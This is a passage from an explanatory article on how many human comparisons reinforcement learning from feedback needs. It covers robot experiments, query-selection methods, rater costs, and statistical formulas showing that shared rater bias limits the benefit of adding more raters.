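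Another way to reduce the number of comparisons needed is to start from a rough hand-written reward and let people correct it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 answers about a simulated robot opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained by the PEBBLE method. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a guide, so the volunteers were not judging by the robot's behavior alone.

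People can also judge several clips at once. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface in which a person picks two groups of clips and says which is better. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the system turns the answer into eight comparisons. One person supplied 1,032 comparisons for a double backflip in 34 minutes. In a study with experts, this interface produced 87% more comparisons than judging pairs did.

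These comparisons are less informative than separate answers, because one mistaken judgement about the groups can make all eight wrong. In simulations of six tasks, agents trained on group judgements earned significantly more reward than agents trained on pairs, but they had an average of 690 comparisons instead of 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave both methods the same number of comparisons, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The simulated user also chose the groups using the true rewards, which a real user can't do.

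### The crowd in HuGE's kitchen

For the simulated kitchen task, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 unpaid volunteers from their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers lived in 13 countries, but 78 were in the United States or Spain. Nearly half were aged 18 to 24, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree. The researchers suggested that each person answer 30 questions, which took about two minutes.

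The crowd gave 2,678 answers, about 25 per person, and the agent trained on them did better than one trained on answers from a program. Torne and colleagues suggest that people supplied more information than the program's simple formula did. Like the people who judged the four-legged robot, the crowd may have noticed useful progress that the formula missed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four raters, who gave 1,670 answers, and the crowd's agent again did better. They take this as a sign that a wider variety of raters does no harm. But the crowd gave 60% more answers, so its advantage may have come from the extra answers rather than the variety of people. Questions came at the same rate in both experiments, so either the crowd's agent trained for longer or the four raters left more questions unanswered. A fairer test would have stopped both groups at 1,670 answers. The result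 still shows that 109 people who each answered a few questions could guide the agent about as well as a small, steady team.

Balsells and colleagues compared different kinds of raters on a simulated task in which an agent moves through four rooms. They used 445 answers from 66 crowd workers, 752 from 29 people who mostly worked in computer science or robotics, 327 from one person with no technical background, and 341 from one expert who knew the project well. The agent learned the task in all four cases. The two single raters are the best comparison because they gave almost the same number of answers, and the expert's knowledge made little difference. The question was easy, though, since raters only had to say which of two positions was closer to a goal.

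### What the physical robots needed

With physical robots, a few hundred comparisons were enough.

| Robot's task | Comparisons | Raters | Training time | Demonstrations beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuGE: picking up and placing an object | about 130 | 1 | 20 or 30 hours | 5 |
| HuGE: drawing the letter U | 150 | 1 | 6 hours | 5 |
| GEAR: driving across a living room | 453 | 40 | 8 hours | about 10 |
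| GEAR: pushing a bowl | 200 | 22 | 1 hour | 10 |

Torne and colleagues give the first training time as 20 hours in their main text and 30 in the appendix. Either way, the rater answered between four and seven questions an hour.

The robots also learned much from the demonstrations. HuGE's goal selector treats every pair of moments in a demonstration as a comparison. A drawing attempt had 12 steps and therefore 13 states, which make 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. Five full-length demonstrations would give 390 comparisons, more than twice as many as the rater supplied. These comparisons overlap heavily, so they carry less information than 390 separate judgements. Still, a developer who plans for 150 comparisons and no demonstrations can expect much slower learning.

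The published results show all four robots improving during training, but not how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from practising what the demonstrations had taught.

For the GEAR experiments, Balsells and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.50 for 12 questions, about $15 an hour. Four of the 12 questions had known answers, so each usable comparison cost about 6 cents. At that rate, the 453 comparisons for the driving robot would have cost about $28, not counting fees or workers whose answers the researchers rejected. In the four-room experiment, they rejected 12 of 78 workers.

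### How often to ask

A developer who asks for feedback less often needs fewer comparisons, but the robot then needs more practice. Torne and colleagues tested this in the four-room task with a program as the rater, waiting 1, 15, 100 or 500 attempts between rounds of questions. With longer waits, the agent needed fewer answers in total but took more steps to learn. Balsells and colleagues found the same trade-off with GEAR.

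The better choice depends on whether human feedback or robot time costs more. In a simulation, attempts are nearly free, so it makes sense to ask for feedback rarely. On a physical robot, they are slow and wear out the hardware. Suppose an hour of robot time is worth $15 and a comparison costs 6.25 cents. Saving an hour then pays for 240 comparisons. Doubling the 130 comparisons for the pick-and-place robot would have cost about $8, which would have paid for itself if it shortened training by about half an hour.

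There is less to gain from asking many questions at once. In the same simulated task, the agent learned in about the same number of steps with 5, 20 or 100 questions per round, but much more slowly with only one. A hundred questions about the states visited in a short period mostly repeat one another. The kitchen experiments used 20 per round, which Torne and colleagues chose by trial and error. Five might not have been enough there, because the kitchen task has more stages than walking through four rooms.

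HuGE also needs fewer human answers because it uses them to train a goal selector, which can score new states that nobody has judged. An earlier method, Dynamical Distance Learning, has a person pick the best state reached so far and sends the agent there, but it doesn't train a model to make such choices later. The goal selector reduced the number of answers needed by 40% when the researchers asked for feedback every 15 or 100 attempts, and by 59% when they asked every 500.

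Those percentages leave out the earlier method's failed runs. Two of its four runs failed altogether when the researchers asked for feedback every 100 attempts, and three of four failed when they asked every 500, so the 59% comes from the one run that succeeded. The larger benefit of the goal selector may be that the agent can keep making progress when answers are rare.

### Choosing which questions to ask

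A comparison teaches the reward model little if the model can already predict the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information in an answer is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first option. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so an even question is worth about five predictable ones.

But a model may give two options even odds either because it does not yet know which is better or because they are equally good, in which case the rater is guessing too. Christiano and colleagues tried to find pairs of the first kind by training three reward models and choosing the pairs on which their predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *PEBBLE* reports that choosing uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference on two simpler tasks.

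Choosing questions one by one can also produce many that test the same thing. Suppose a robot's reward depends on its speed and on how high it jumps. If the clips in every pair differ only in speed, no number of answers will show how much height matters. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose a whole batch of comparisons that is as informative as possible. They prove limits on how much reward the agent loses while learning and on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Many raters can also work on the same batch at once, each in their own time.

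*SENIOR* (2025) selects which questions to ask people and rewards the learner for visiting unfamiliar states that people seem to prefer. It reports faster learning on simulated and physical robots.

Another approach is for the agent to ask for help only when it is stuck. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rule called SPARQ, in which the agent asks if its performance gets worse or stops improving for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again. They tested the rule on a simulated arm that picks up a cube, with a program instead of a person giving the feedback.

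| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ used half as many questions as always asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They say their rule spreads questions more evenly, which could be easier on a human helper. The rule also requires a measure of progress, such as the distance to the cube, and many developers ask people for feedback because they have no such measure.

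Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer benefit. Their agent learns from a task reward and from several trainers who call its actions right or wrong. It estimates each trainer's accuracy much as in Yamagata's earlier Pac-Man work. After an attempt, it calculates the probability p that each action it took was the best of the N available, and rescales it as

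p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

Its uncertainty about the action is then

−p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂ (1 − p′)

and it asks about the actions with the highest values. With four possible actions, uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 25%, which is what a blind guess would give. It falls to 0.22 when p is 90% and to 0.19 when p is 1%.

The most realistic test used a simulator in which the agent chose insulin doses for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Five simulated trainers, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, each responded about 10% of the time. The table shows how much of the training period the patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range.

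| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback on random actions already gave most of the improvement. In small grid games, asking for feedback on uncertain actions instead helped most on maps where every successful route passes through a few narrow gaps. In a taxi game with many good routes, it made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues suggest that an agent can be uncertain between several good actions, and that asking about these wastes feedback.

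Choosing who answers each question, which this method doesn't do, could save more feedback. When two options are close in quality, one answer from a rater who is 90% accurate is worth about 16 from raters who are 60% accurate, because the value of an answer is proportional to (2 × accuracy − 1)². A developer who has estimated raters' accuracy could therefore send difficult questions to the most accurate raters. None of the experiments above tested this with real people.

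### How error falls as comparisons accumulate

Suppose raters prefer one option to another 60% of the time. With n independent answers, the margin of error on that share is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 92 answers, the margin of error is 10 points, just enough to distinguish 60% from an even split. A developer needs about 380 answers if the true share is 55%, and about 9,600 if it is 51%. Halving the gap between the true share and 50% roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

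Fortunately, an agent seldom needs to settle one pair this precisely. A thousand states form 499,500 pairs, but even perfect answers would have to cover only a small part of them to put all the states in order. A reward model needs fewer still if it can work out a state's score from its features. If the score is a weighted sum of d features, and the comparisons vary all of them, the typical error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to

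√(d / n)

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant features. The formula does not include the number of possible states. This helps explain why a few hundred comparisons can be enough for a robot with one goal, while a general chatbot needs many more.

Balsells and colleagues also point out that a comparison provides only one bit of information. Their 453 comparisons therefore contain at most 57 bytes, about as much as a short line of text. A robot can use this to learn roughly which way to go, but it needs demonstrations and practice to learn how to turn its wheels.

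Longer clips contain more for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing two clips improved the reward model much more than comparing two single frames, although it helped less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a while to understand what was happening. HuGE can use still pictures because its raters judge only how close a state is to the goal, not how well the robot is moving.

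### How many raters to put on each question

With a fixed number of ratings, it is usually better to ask about more things than to ask more people about each one. Suppose a developer wants to know a chatbot's average quality and can afford B ratings. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality from one answer to the next, and σ that of the raters' random errors. If r people rate each answer, the variance of the estimated average is

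(r × τ² + σ²) / B

which is smallest when r is 1. With τ at 10 points, σ at 20 and a budget of 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.7 points with one rater per answer and 1.2 with ten. Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which spreading the same number of answers over more pairs improved the ranking, shows the same advantage for comparisons.

The calculation changes if each item is expensive to produce. A clip of a physical robot may take minutes of robot time, and a person can judge it in seconds. The best number of raters per item is then

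(σ / τ) × √(cost of an item / cost of a rating)

If a clip costs nine times as much as a rating, this gives 2 × 3 = 6.

Developers also need several raters per question when they need to be confident in each verdict, for example when building a test set. If each rater is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of nine raters is right 90% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 15. If errors have a correlation of 0.1, going from ten raters to 20 is equivalent to adding fewer than two independent raters.

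### What language models need

Chatbots need many more comparisons, and the returns diminish quickly. In Aouad and colleagues' rule, quality follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from their 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would increase that square root by only about 9%.

Better data can help more than additional data. Huang and colleagues' method raised win rates even though it discarded 29% of MultiPref's comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B with 14,000 logged conversations and no paid raters.

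Users' ratings are free, but collecting enough of them takes a lot of traffic. Collecting 10,000 thumbs up or down would take about 1.7 million exchanges at the rate Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers. Collecting 10,000 hearts would take 10 million messages at Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages. A large product can reach these numbers quickly, but a hospital's internal assistant might take years.

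A small model that learns one narrow job can need far less feedback if somebody checks the outcomes. Kongsilp's shopping assistant improved in two weeks with only 420 attempts. At this scale, a few wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of hundreds more labels, as in the runs ruined by one to three misleading messages.

### Why no number is enough against a shared bias

The formulas above assume that raters' errors are random. If raters share a bias, we can turn the earlier formula for the error of an average around to find how many are needed to reach a target:

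number of raters = σ² / (target error² − bias²)

With a shared bias of 8 points and random errors of 20, as in the earlier example, the numbers are as follows.

| Target error | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 |
| 9 points | 24 |
| 8.5 points | 49 |
| 8.1 points | 249 |
| 8 points or less | No number is enough |

The first dozen raters do nearly all the useful work. After that, a developer pays more and more to approach the wrong answer.

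This limit remains even though HuGE separates exploration from policy training. In the earlier floor-plan example, more comparisons would only make the goal selector choose the dead end more consistently.

A developer can measure such a bias with a modest number of trusted judgements, but not with thousands more ordinary ones. In the earlier example of volunteers who favoured longer answers, the developer could measure their error to within about 5 percentage points by having experts judge about 270 randomly chosen pairs that volunteers had also judged. Even 26 pairs would usually show which way the volunteers lean.
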